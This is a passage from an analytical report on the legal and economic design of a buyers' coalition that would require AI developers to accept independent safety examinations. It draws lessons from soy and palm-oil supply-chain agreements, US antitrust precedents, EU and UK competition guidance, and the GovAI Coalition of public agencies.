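Wide coverage helped in the Amazon, where almost all the soy had to pass through a small group of traders and farmers had few other buyers. In the Cerrado, companies with similar commitments handle less than half of soy exports, so farmers can more easily sell to somebody else. The nearest equivalent in AI to the Amazon traders is the cloud companies, which have strong reasons not to join a coalition.

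However, low leakage does not guarantee that a coalition achieves anything. *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector achieve high compliance* reports that palm oil companies typically applied their commitments to all their operations, which probably kept direct leakage low. But the commitments had little or no additional effect on deforestation.

Import rules can change what is sold to buyers who never agreed to a standard. Villoria and colleagues simulated a European rule under which every company that exported soy to Europe had to keep deforestation out of all the soy it bought in Brazil. The rule would have prevented 419,000 hectares of deforestation in Brazil after leakage, more than twice as much as the moratorium. Europe took only 9% of Brazil's soy exports in 2017, but most exporters sold to both Europe and China. The result depends on the assumption that keeping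 two separate supplies would be too expensive for them. If they could cheaply send deforestation-free soy to Europe and the rest to China, the rule would achieve much less.

AI companies have even more reason not to make separate products for different markets, because a second frontier model would cost so much to train. The European Union's testing requirements could therefore make models safer for customers elsewhere. But a developer could release a model in other countries first and test it for Europe later, leaving everyone else with an untested model in the meantime.

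A law can also preserve a coalition's standard after its members leave. Rausch and colleagues point to a 2023 Brazilian decree that lets the environment ministry publish a list of farms with no deforestation since 2008, the moratorium's cut-off year. Any buyer could use the list without joining an agreement. The European Union's deforestation law has a 2020 cut-off. Rausch and colleagues warn against moving the moratorium's date to match it, because farmers who saw past clearing pardoned once might expect it to happen again. Similarly, an AI law that exempted every model already on sale could encourage developers to rush to release new ones before the next deadline.

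## American antitrust law on joint demands by buyers

An AI buyers' coalition in the United States could be accused, as Brazil's soy traders were, of illegally agreeing on what its members would refuse to buy. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts strike down only agreements that restrain it unreasonably.

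### How courts test an agreement

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, describes the two tests that courts apply to agreements between companies. Under the per se rule, courts condemn price-fixing and agreements to divide up a market without examining their effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs harm to competition against benefits. The plaintiff usually has to show that the companies have enough market power to do real harm, and few plaintiffs succeed.

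Section 1 applies only if separate companies have made an agreement. A bank does not violate it by deciding alone to stop using a model, even if another bank reads the same safety report and makes the same decision. However, a court may infer an agreement if the two banks discussed the decision first.

Buyers can form an illegal cartel just as sellers can. In *Mandeville Island Farms v. American Crystal Sugar* (1948), the Supreme Court applied the Sherman Act to sugar refiners accused of agreeing on the price they would pay California beet farmers. When buyers hold a price down together, suppliers tend to produce less. If members of an AI coalition agreed on a maximum price per token, they would risk the per se rule, so the coalition should not combine a safety condition with a joint demand for a discount.

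A company that wins an antitrust suit collects three times its losses. Suppose the ten companies in the first example stop buying, and the developer loses $5 million in profit on each. If a court found the boycott illegal, they would owe $150 million, or $15 million each if they split it equally. The developer could also collect the whole sum from one member, and that member would have no right to make the others contribute. In the later example of conditional pledges, each member gained $300,000 from a successful coalition. A 2% chance of paying $15 million would cancel that gain, even before legal fees.

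### Boycotts, good intentions and private standards

The Supreme Court has narrowed the per se rule for group boycotts since the 1980s. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a cooperative that bought and stored goods for about 100 office-supply shops expelled one of them without a hearing, and the shop sued. The Court refused to apply the per se rule because the shop had not shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something that competitors needed. A year later, in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists*, the Court said the rule had generally been limited to cases where companies with market power boycott suppliers or customers to discourage them from dealing with a competitor.

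Ten banks, retailers and manufacturers don't compete with Anthropic, so the per se rule probably wouldn't apply to their refusal to buy Claude. The risk would be much greater if a member also sold AI. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), gas companies refused to supply gas for a burner that their trade association had not approved. The burner's maker alleged that its competitors had influenced the association's tests, and the Court held that the conduct alleged would be a per se violation. An organiser therefore has a legal reason as well as a commercial one to leave out competitors such as Google and Cursor.

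A boycott can be illegal even if its motive is good. In 1983 about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C. stopped accepting new cases from the city, which paid them $30 an hour for court time to defend poor people. They demanded higher pay, arguing that it would give their clients a better defence, and the city soon raised their pay. But in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the lawyers had illegally fixed prices.

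The lawyers had relied on *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), in which the Court held that the First Amendment protected a nonviolent boycott of white-owned shops by Black residents of a Mississippi county demanding racial equality. The Court later refused to extend this protection to the lawyers because they wanted more money for themselves, whereas the Mississippi boycotters had sought no special advantage. An AI coalition falls between these two cases. It wants to protect outsiders, but its members are businesses that would also benefit from safer models, so they would be rash to count on the First Amendment.

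Members also cannot defend a joint demand by arguing that safety matters more than competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the rule of reason concerns a restraint's effect on competition, not whether competition is good for the public. A coalition would do better to argue that an examination helps competition by letting buyers identify and reward careful developers.

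One appeals court has been more willing to weigh social benefits. When the government sued a group of universities for setting financial aid together, the court in *United States v. Brown University* (1993) said the trial judge should have considered whether this helped poorer students attend. Orrick's *Rethinking Buy-Side Antitrust "Group Boycotts"* (2026) summarises an article in which two of the firm's antitrust lawyers cite the case to show that social benefits count under the rule of reason. But the decision binds federal courts in only a few states.

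Private standards can also create antitrust risk. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its model code. They won by four votes. The Supreme Court observed that an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to buy certain products. It accepted that standards can help competition if they rest on expert judgement and the process keeps out people with an interest in excluding a competitor. The case concerned whether the steel makers' campaign was immune from antitrust law as lobbying, and the Court held that it was not, even though many governments routinely copied the code into law.

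### The universities' plan for factory wages

The Justice Department has approved something close to a buyers' safety standard for clothing. The Worker Rights Consortium, which monitors factories that make clothes with universities' names and logos, wanted universities to adopt tougher contract terms together. It asked the department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge a plan. The department at first declined to clear the plan, in January 2008, according to *Designated Suppliers Program* (Nova, 2008).

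The Consortium's second attempt succeeded. The department's approval (Pozen 2011) is dated 16 December 2011, one day after the formal request, so the two sides had evidently discussed it beforehand. Nova (2012) confirms that the Consortium made modest changes on the department's guidance.

About 181 universities were affiliated with the Consortium. Each could choose whether to put the proposed terms in its contracts with clothing companies. If it did, the company had to:

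- bring its factories into line with the university's labour code within six months;
- pay factories enough to give workers a living wage, on average about three times what comparable factories paid;
- make sure the factories respected workers' right to join a union and bargain collectively;
- buy a set percentage of the clothes from approved factories, on contracts of at least three years;
- add a label with information about working conditions.

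The Consortium would inspect the factories, publish its findings and remove persistent offenders from the approved list. If a factory and a clothing company disagreed about a fair price, an arbitrator would decide.

In barely a page of legal analysis, Pozen reasoned that universities and clothing companies could decline the terms, and that the terms were unlikely to have much effect on competition for licences or in clothing sales. Pozen also thought the affected factories probably employed only a tiny share of workers in the labour market. The plan might even increase competition, because companies that treated workers well could prove it to shoppers.

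Pozen evidently did not think a joint demand was illegal merely because it would cost suppliers a lot of money. Tripling wages costs more than admitting an evaluator. The Consortium would report serious violations to the universities, but the letter mentions no promise by the universities to drop an offender together. The absence of such a promise may have mattered as much as the optional terms did.

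An AI coalition could copy the optional terms, the published inspections and the label. It would have more difficulty showing that its effect on the market was small, because there are only a few frontier AI companies and all of them might have to comply. The coalition's members could still be small buyers. Ten of Anthropic's average large customers together supply 0.06% of its revenue, a share that would ease antitrust concerns but give Anthropic little reason to accept the coalition's conditions.

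The letter also gives limited protection. It states what the department intended in 2011, assuming the Consortium had described the plan accurately. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Will Not Challenge Worker Rights Consortium's Designated Suppliers Program* explains that the department reserved the right to sue if the plan turned out to harm competition. A private company could have sued immediately.

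### X's lawsuit against its advertisers

The most threatening recent case concerns advertisers, who buy space on social media. In 2019 the World Federation of Advertisers set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which developed common "brand safety" standards for content that advertisers might want to avoid. Many large advertisers cut their spending on Twitter, now X, after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. In August 2024 X sued the federation and several companies, alleging that they had organised an illegal boycott through GARM.

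Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case on 26 March 2026, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026). Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content*, which is very hostile to X, quotes the ruling at length. Boyle found that X had not shown antitrust injury, the kind of harm antitrust law exists to prevent, as a private plaintiff must. X did not allege that a competing platform had organised the boycott to take its business. GARM was a group of customers pursuing their own interests, not a middleman that bought advertising space and then stopped X from selling to its customers directly. Boyle thought their decision was no different from customers deciding for themselves not to deal with X.

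Boyle's reasoning would help a coalition of companies that only use AI, but X has appealed, and the appeals court may reject that reasoning. Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, argues that when companies bargain jointly with a trading partner, the harm falls directly on that partner, whether or not any of its competitors took part. MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026) reports that the Justice Department took X's side in August.

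The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine* may carry more weight because the institute supports neither party. The institute argues that Boyle confused whether X suffered antitrust injury with whether the boycott harmed competition. X alleged that a group of buyers with great collective power kept it from competing for sales. If that was illegal, the institute argues, X's lost revenue was antitrust injury. The institute takes no position on whether the boycott actually harmed competition.

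X settled with the federation in July 2026 (Holt, 2026, *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute*) but continued its appeal against ten advertisers. In the latest reported step, Mars, CVS, Nestlé and others asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal, arguing that X sued only because it had lost customers to competitors (Law360, *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*). Even if X wins the appeal, it will have to prove that the advertisers made an agreement and that it harmed competition.

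GARM closed within days of the lawsuit, before the court ruled, and had already faced a congressional investigation. Techdirt describes an email in which GARM's leader told an advertiser that each member made its own decisions. X replied that GARM's rules required members to agree in advance to joint action, according to MLex's *X Corp. says advertisers can't dodge US group boycott claims* (2025). An AI coalition should state in its rules that members are free to decide for themselves, because a judge can find that more easily there than in an email.

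### The Federal Trade Commission and the advertising agencies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. In April 2026 the FTC (2026) and several states accused WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, which buy advertising for other companies, of illegally agreeing on a "Brand Safety Floor" with their main competitors. According to Proskauer's summary of the complaint, from 2018 the six largest agencies adopted common standards when they should have competed by offering advertisers different ones.

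WPP, Publicis and Dentsu settled without admitting or denying wrongdoing, according to Campaign Asia's *FTC settles alleged boycott and 'unlawful collusion' between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu*. Havas was the last of the six agencies to settle, in June (MediaPost, *FTC*, 2026), and the FTC says its orders against the others are final. No court has tested the FTC's theory, because all six settled.

The agencies were in a weaker legal position than X's advertisers because WPP and Publicis compete to choose websites for other companies' ads, and the common standard removed one of the ways they could compete. Mars and CVS don't compete in that business. In AI, consulting firms and software companies that choose models for their clients are in a similar position to the agencies. They should be free to follow a coalition's standard, but it would be safer for them not to write it together.

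Politics affects which coalitions attract attention. The FTC accused the agencies of depriving "disfavored" political viewpoints of revenue. *Making sense of the latest GOP attack on corporate climate action* (Giles, 2026) reports that Republican state attorneys general have accused CDP, which checks RE100 members' data, of belonging to a "climate cartel". The attorneys general have also demanded documents from groups that work on packaging and from companies that work with them, such as Target and Coca-Cola. These campaigns rarely lead to charges, but they can frighten members away. The Cato Institute's *Judge Tosses Musk's Antitrust Suit Against Departing X Advertisers* notes that courts have not settled how far the First Amendment limits government attacks on ideological boycotts.

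One of these disputes, *Texas v. BlackRock*, did reach court. A group of states accused three asset managers of using their shares in competing coal companies to reduce coal production. Vanguard settled in February 2026 and agreed not to push companies to cut their emissions, while BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the case. The states are suing them as shareholders who could influence several competitors from within. Members of an AI coalition would have no such control over developers unless they also held large stakes in them.

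### Agreements between AI companies

In September 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), similar behavior by competitors is not enough, and several executives can say that AI is moving too fast without promising one another anything.

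Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that AI companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a 2024 submission in which Anthropic had already asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination were legal.

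The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to issue guidance. Guidance would also be more useful to buyers, because an exemption for talks between AI companies would not cover their customers.

If the leading AI companies all agree to pause, customers have no alternative. Felstead explains that courts could treat a pause as a restriction of output, one of the main things the Sherman Act was meant to prevent. By contrast, if ten customers together ask for an examination, developers can refuse and sell to everyone else, and they still compete with one another for the ten customers' business.

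Buyers could lose this advantage if they helped developers coordinate. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), an appeals court upheld a ruling against the retailer for persuading toy makers to restrict sales to discount warehouses. Each toy maker had agreed on the understanding that its competitors would do the same. A coalition could still ask Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for the same thing on the same day, but it should not pass assurances from one developer to another about what each will do.

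### Four designs for the ten-company coalition

The table ranks four versions of the ten-company coalition from safest to riskiest.

| Design | What the ten companies do | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Shared information | Pay for one evaluation, read the results and decide separately what to buy | Members also discuss prices or plans to switch |
| Voluntary standard | Publish a contract clause that any of them may use | AI companies shape the clause to exclude a competitor |
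| Joint tender | Combine their orders and invite developers to bid | The group is large enough to force prices down |
| Agreed refusal to buy | Promise one another not to use unexamined models | A court or regulator treats it as an illegal boycott |

A helpful precedent for sharing information dates from 2006, when the Department of Justice said it would not oppose a database in which clothing companies could share information about conditions in factories. Companies that looked up the same factory could still make different decisions about it. A similar database for AI might also qualify under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge certain joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to actual losses. But Felstead points out that the act excludes agreements to restrict output.

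A voluntary standard is slightly riskier, because it could hide an agreement not to buy. Members should let independent experts write it, publish their reasons and give every developer a chance to object. The monitor's staff also need to be free of conflicts of interest. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held an engineering society liable after volunteers with ties to one manufacturer used the society's name to suggest that a competitor's boiler device was unsafe.

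A joint tender involves an agreement about price, but courts usually accept joint purchasing by small buyers because it can save money, as the Supreme Court noted in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*. Under guidance for hospitals that was in force until 2023, the agencies would normally leave joint purchasing alone if the group bought less than 35% of the product and the purchases came to less than 20% of each competing member's revenue. The guidance never covered AI, but ten average large customers would be far below both limits. Members should remain free to buy elsewhere. A joint promise to pay extra for an examined model is in roughly the same legal position, since it adds to demand.

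The coalition's original plan, an agreed refusal to buy, is the riskiest of the four. A court would probably judge it under the rule of reason, and the coalition could well win, because its members are small and do not compete with the developer. But winning might take years. X's case took 19 months to reach a dismissal and is still going on.

Several features that would make the refusal more effective would also make it harder to defend. Orrick's lawyers argue that buyers should face boycott claims only if each refuses on condition that the others do and the aim is to protect someone from competition. An assurance contract meets the first condition almost by definition. A rule that binds a bank only if its main competitors also sign comes close to meeting the second, since its purpose is to stop those competitors from gaining an advantage with a newer model. Deposits would give a plaintiff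 written proof of the agreement, and a joint freeze on new spending would look like a plan to restrict purchases.

The ten companies could reduce the risk by turning their pledge into a voluntary standard. Each would adopt its own policy, on its own date, and could drop it without paying anything. Developers would then have less reason to believe that all ten would leave.

Before announcing anything, the companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. Singh recommends this for Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies early access to a powerful model so that they could fix security flaws. Singh worries that members could gain an unfair advantage over outsiders. The department issued several letters quickly during the Covid-19 pandemic. It and the FTC withdrew their guidance on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for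 comments on new guidance in February 2026. But the department backs X's appeal, so it might be slow to approve a coalition that plans to withhold business. The companies would therefore have a better chance if they asked about shared information or a voluntary standard.

### Public agencies and lobbying

Public buyers have more freedom. The Supreme Court held in *US Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004) that the federal government is not subject to the Sherman Act. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), it exempted a California programme that limited raisin sales to raise their price, because the state itself had imposed the programme. Cities and other local bodies can share this immunity if state law clearly authorises them to limit competition. The Court left open in *City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991) whether the immunity covers a state that acts as an ordinary customer.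 A 1984 law protects local governments from antitrust damages even when they lack this immunity.

A company that joins a public agency's purchase is immune from antitrust law only if it acts under a clear state policy and state officials supervise what it does. Encouragement from politicians is not enough. The Department of Justice recounts that the Apparel Industry Partnership had President Clinton's backing but still asked for a business review before it wrote its labour standards.

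Companies can lobby together with little antitrust risk. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had campaigned for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply to the campaign, even if the railroads wanted to destroy their competitors. The ten companies could therefore ask Congress to require an independent examination of every frontier model, and AI companies could join them. But an agreement to stop buying until Congress acted would not be protected as lobbying. The Court condemned the Washington lawyers' boycott even though they, too, wanted the government to change its policy.

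## Competition law in Europe, Britain and elsewhere

In the European Union, companies don't normally break the law just by agreeing to stop buying a product because of how the supplier makes it. This puts the ten-company coalition in a better initial legal position there than in the United States, although it would have to change how it negotiates with AI companies.

### From prohibition to exemption

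Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. An agreement to fix prices restricts competition "by object", so a regulator can condemn it without showing that prices rose. For most other agreements, the regulator has to show that noticeable harm to competition is likely.

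An agreement that restricts competition can still be legal under Article 101(3) if the companies prove that it brings real improvements, such as better products, and gives customers a fair share of the benefit. They must also prove that every restriction is necessary to achieve the improvements and that enough competition remains. Companies once asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to approve their agreements in advance. Since 2004 they have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal, so they rely heavily on the Commission's guidelines, although these do not bind the courts.

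### Purchasing groups and buyer cartels

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023), members of a purchasing group may negotiate terms together and then sign separate contracts. In a buyer cartel, members agree on the prices they will pay or the terms they will accept, and then deal with the supplier separately. The Commission gives the example of five recycling companies that agree on the most they will pay for a used phone. They buy only 12% of the phones on the market, but their agreement is illegal whatever its effects. Members of a buyer cartel do not have to compete as sellers, so a bank and a retailer could form one.

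A publicly announced agreement can still be a cartel. A buying group is legally safer if it has written rules and tells suppliers that it is negotiating for members who will be bound by the result. It does not always have to name those members, especially if they are small. A coalition might therefore be able to withhold the names of its first signatories from an AI company that wanted to tempt them away with discounts.

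In 2025 the European Commission fined carmakers and their trade association about €458 million, partly for a buyer cartel, according to De Brauw's *Antitrust and ESG* (2025). The carmakers agreed not to pay the businesses that dismantle old cars. They also agreed not to promote information about recycling, which reduced the pressure on each of them to do more than the law required. An AI coalition would run a similar risk if it told members not to advertise that they used models safer than its rules required.

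A genuine purchasing group is unlikely to have market power if its members together make no more than 15% of purchases in the market where they buy, and no more than 15% of sales in any market where they compete. A larger group may still be legal, but its effects need a detailed assessment. One of the European Commission's concerns is that powerful buyers could squeeze a supplier until it stops investing. This is less likely when customers need the supplier's product and cannot easily replace it, as is broadly the case for a frontier AI company.

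The 15% threshold helped BMW, Mercedes, Volkswagen and thyssenkrupp, which asked the Commission in 2025 whether they could negotiate patent licences together. Many other industries use the same patents, so the group's share of demand was unlikely to exceed the threshold. De Brauw adds that patent owners could decline to negotiate with the group.

Members of a purchasing group may also stop ordering a product temporarily while they negotiate over it. The Commission does not generally regard this as a restriction by object. It takes the same view of an agreement to stop buying from suppliers because of their production methods or working conditions, although it would still examine the effects. It is much stricter if buyers use a joint purchasing agreement to shut out one of their competitors.

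### Conditions for a shared standard

Buyers could also adopt a common standard. The European Commission considers a sustainability standard unlikely to harm competition noticeably if it meets six conditions:

- the process for writing it is transparent and open to all interested competitors;
- companies that do not want to follow it remain free not to;
- companies that adopt it can set themselves higher standards;
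- participants exchange only the sensitive information that the standard requires;
- companies that did not help write it can adopt it later on fair terms;
- it does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants' combined share of every affected market is no more than 20%.

A standard that fails one of these conditions may still be legal, but its effects then need a separate assessment. One of the Commission's examples is a label for tropical fruit from producers that pay fair wages and do not use child labour. The labelled fruit costs more, but traders can also sell fruit without the label. A label for examined AI models could work the same way. A software company could offer one product built on an examined model and a cheaper one built on an unexamined model.

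Companies take even less risk if they share a database of general information about suppliers' conduct and remain free to buy from anyone. This normally falls outside Article 101, as long as members do not use the database to tell one another who their suppliers are.

### Whether AI safety counts as sustainability

The Commission's definition of sustainability covers economic and social development as well as the environment. Its examples include human rights, resilient infrastructure and animal welfare. AI safety is not among them, but the list is open-ended. Protecting hospitals from cyberattacks seems to fit the definition well. Preventing people from losing control of an AI system is a less obvious fit, though the definition also covers the needs of future generations. In any case, the rules on joint purchasing apply to any product, whatever the group's motive.

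If the coalition restricts competition and needs an exemption, only benefits that reach customers in the affected market count, so benefits to outsiders are not enough on their own. Customer benefits can include the satisfaction of protecting other people, if customers would pay for it, and the customers' own share of a benefit to society. For example, drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air. But people who buy clothes made from sustainable cotton mostly live far from the cotton fields, so less pollution there counts only if they would pay more for the clothes.

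The coalition's customers are more like the drivers, because anyone may need a hospital. Suppose a safety condition costs these customers €30 million and prevents an expected €100 million of harm, spread evenly across the population. If the customers are 20% of the population, they receive €20 million of the benefit and the agreement fails the test, even though society gains a net €70 million. If they are 40%, they receive €40 million and the agreement passes.

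The companies would also need objective, verifiable evidence of the benefit. Nobody can yet measure the most catastrophic AI risks reliably, so a coalition would do better to design an agreement that needs no exemption.

### The Dutch chicken agreement

In 2013 Dutch supermarkets, poultry farmers and meat processors planned to replace ordinary chicken with the "Chicken of Tomorrow". The birds would live for 45 days instead of 40, with 19 to a square metre instead of 21. Supermarkets sold 95% of the chicken Dutch consumers bought, so shoppers would have had little else to choose from.

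In January 2015 the Dutch competition authority, ACM, decided that the "Chicken of Tomorrow", an industry-wide plan to replace ordinary chicken in shops with chicken raised in better conditions, restricted competition and did not qualify for an exemption. ACM had asked more than 1,600 consumers to choose between chickens with different prices and living conditions. *Valuing Sustainability?* (van der Veer, 2015) reports that they were willing to pay another 82 cents a kilo for the improvements, which would cost €1.46. ACM assumed that shops would pass on the whole cost, leaving consumers 64 cents a kilo worse off. According to ACM's *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition*, removing ordinary chicken from the shelves also went too far.

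ACM also doubted that supermarkets needed an agreement, since they already sold some chicken from better-treated birds. Van der Veer, an economist at a consultancy, was not convinced, because organic chicken appeals to people who worry less about price, while a supermarket that replaced its cheapest chicken could lose many customers to its rivals. Surveys of willingness to pay also favour causes that consumers already know about, and most shoppers know more about chicken welfare than about an AI company's defences against theft.

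Later events partly supported ACM. In 2020 it found, in *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable*, that virtually all the chicken in Dutch supermarkets came from birds with better lives than the plan had promised. Independent labels had helped. But ACM was assessing the results of its own decision, and its study does not show whether the plan would have slowed this progress or brought some of it sooner.

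ACM has since become more lenient. De Brauw reports that ACM has promised not to act against certain sustainability agreements even if they may not satisfy the Commission's rules. In 2025 ACM informally approved plans to make the supply chains for stone, textiles and metals more responsible.

### Electric equipment in ports

Most vehicles that move containers around European ports run on diesel. Electric ones cost more, and different manufacturers' chargers are often incompatible. In December 2024 APM Terminals, part of the shipping group Maersk, asked the Commission whether port operators could jointly buy electric vehicles and set minimum technical specifications for them.

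In July 2025 the Commission replied that it had no concerns, provided that each operator remained free to buy vehicles independently, the group capped the volume it bought together, and members shared only the information needed to run the scheme. CDE Almería's *Commission issues guidance on sustainability deal to cut CO₂ emissions* (2025) explains that the guidance applies for five years, but that the EU's Court of Justice could still reach a different conclusion. A&L Goodbody's *A Turning Point for Sustainability Cooperation under Competition Law* (2025) names AI among the industries in which businesses could ask for similar guidance.

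The plan would be a good template for an AI coalition that wanted to tender for examined models. It gives less support to a boycott, because the port operators were combining orders for a better product, whereas the ten companies would refuse to buy models that had not been examined.

### Britain's special treatment of climate agreements

Under the Green Agreements Guidance it published in 2023, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) counts only benefits to the customers affected when it assesses most environmental agreements, much as the European Commission does. But it counts benefits to all British consumers when an agreement combats climate change. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the CMA treats these agreements differently because it considers the harm from climate change exceptional.

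If the CMA treated AI safety in the same way, the condition that prevents €100 million of harm would easily justify its €30 million cost. But the guidance covers only environmental agreements. According to Stephenson Harwood's *A green light or a cautious approach*, the CMA assesses even agreements on working conditions under its general guidance on cooperation between competitors. Supporters of an AI coalition could argue that catastrophic AI risks are exceptional too, but they would have to persuade the CMA to extend its policy.

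The CMA gave the Fairtrade Foundation the first informal opinion under the guidance in November 2023. Supermarkets planned to promise to buy extra Fairtrade bananas, coffee or cocoa for three to five years, so that farmers could afford to invest in greener methods. The CMA (2023) thought this was unlikely to harm competition, partly because the plan would cover less than 15% of British banana imports, 10% of cocoa imports and 5% of coffee imports. Supermarkets would still set their own retail prices and could buy other products elsewhere. The CMA did not consider the plan's non-environmental benefits to farmers, because its policy did not cover them.

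A second opinion, in 2024, concerned a plan more like the AI coalition's. The environmental charity WWF-UK wanted competing supermarkets to require net-zero targets from the suppliers responsible for at least 80% of each supermarket's supply-chain emissions, according to the CMA's *Informal guidance on WWF's proposal WWF Basket climate action*. Supermarkets could offer better payment terms to suppliers that met the deadlines and penalise or drop those that did not, as Linklaters' *Informal guidance for WWF-UK on sustainable collaboration* explains.

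The CMA did not expect to take action against the plan. It told supermarkets to consider suppliers' feedback and to come back to it if they received credible evidence of serious problems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *CMA publishes informal guidance on WWF-UK climate change agreement* (2024). The guidance shows that a British regulator can accept joint demands backed by a threat to drop suppliers. But the CMA relied partly on the climate benefits, which an AI coalition could not claim. Leigh Day reports that the CMA also saw little risk to shoppers because supermarkets would keep competing on price and quality. AI buyers could make the same argument.

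### Authorisation in Australia

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission can authorise an agreement that might otherwise break competition law if the likely public benefit outweighs the likely harm. It consults the public first and can impose conditions or a time limit. Unlike a European guidance letter, an authorisation protects the parties from lawsuits under the competition rules it covers. The City of Melbourne and other councils, universities and companies obtained an authorisation before jointly buying electricity from a new wind farm.

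Australia's authorisation system would suit an AI coalition because the public benefit can include benefits to people who are not customers. The coalition could therefore cite the protection of hospitals directly as a public benefit. But the authorisation would not protect the coalition outside Australia.

### What the ten companies would have to change

The ten companies plan to announce a common condition and then deal with AI companies separately. The European Commission warns buyers not to agree on quality or sources of supply among themselves before each negotiates alone. The ten could reply that they are merely rejecting models because of how developers test them, which the Commission normally allows. It would be safer to appoint a representative to negotiate the condition openly for all ten, under written rules, while each company negotiated its own price.

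The members' market share should not be a problem. Even if they supplied a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, they would account for only about 16% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined sales. Including Google and smaller developers would lower that share, although a regulator might define the market more narrowly. A rule that binds a bank only if its main competitors also sign would be riskier, because together those banks could easily make more than 15% of sales in their own market.

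The table gives some further changes that would reduce the risk.

| Original plan | Safer version | What the coalition gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Members buy no unexamined models | Members spend at least 70% of their AI budgets on examined ones | Some of its leverage |
| Members withdraw until the developer agrees | Members pause orders while their representative negotiates | The threat of a long boycott |
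| Members check one another's invoices | An outside firm checks them and reports only who has complied | The firm's fee |
| Ten companies write the condition | Other buyers and developers can comment, and any buyer can join later | Some speed and control |

The ten have such a small market share that they could probably keep the complete ban on unexamined models. The percentage target would become more useful as the coalition grew, because customers who wanted an unexamined model would have fewer places to find one.

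Following European rules would not protect the coalition in the United States or Brazil, and De Brauw advises companies to limit where an agreement applies if necessary. The ten could apply their pledge only to European purchases. This would reduce the American legal risk but not remove it, because the Sherman Act can also cover foreign agreements that harm American exporters. Members would also have only their European spending to bargain with, though people in other countries would still benefit if developers sold the same models everywhere.

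## Public agencies that buy AI together

American companies that set joint purchasing terms face a serious antitrust risk, but the risk is much smaller for cities. More than 600 public bodies belong to the GovAI Coalition, whose members ask AI vendors the same questions before buying. It is the closest thing to a working buyer coalition in AI, although most of its members buy finished products such as chatbots and permit-review tools, often from small firms.

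### How the GovAI Coalition works

San José, California, led the launch of the coalition in October 2023, together with a county, an Oregon transport authority, a Colorado state department and cities such as Cleveland and San Antonio. The coalition had more than 300 members by December 2024, according to *The Power of the Collective Purse* (Sharma and Adler, 2024). It has since grown to 600, and over 50 vendors take part in its activities, according to *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026).

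Only government bodies can vote, and only if their jurisdiction's leaders have formally approved their membership. Anyone can attend the meetings. Vendors mostly listen, but they may comment on proposed requirements and correct mistakes about the technology, as long as they don't advertise. Small places have influence too. Nederland, Colorado, which has about 1,500 residents, has run one of the main working groups.

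The coalition's best-known product is its AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions about what a system is for, what data the vendor trained it on, how well it performs and who has tested it. The coalition keeps completed forms in a shared registry, so a vendor can answer once instead of separately for each agency, and a town with no AI specialist can read the same answers. Vendors now generally have to complete the form to join the coalition or sell to its members, though some agencies write it into their tenders and others only ask for it in early conversations.

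Members can also use a standard vendor agreement, a set of contract terms that an agency can adapt and attach to a purchase. An agency can enforce terms that a vendor has signed, whereas a vague answer on a form may not bind the vendor. But each agency still has to persuade the vendor to sign.

Sharma and Adler report that members struggled to get vendors to complete the form when they asked alone, and had more success asking together. This evidence is thin because the article gives no figures or examples and is openly enthusiastic about the coalition.

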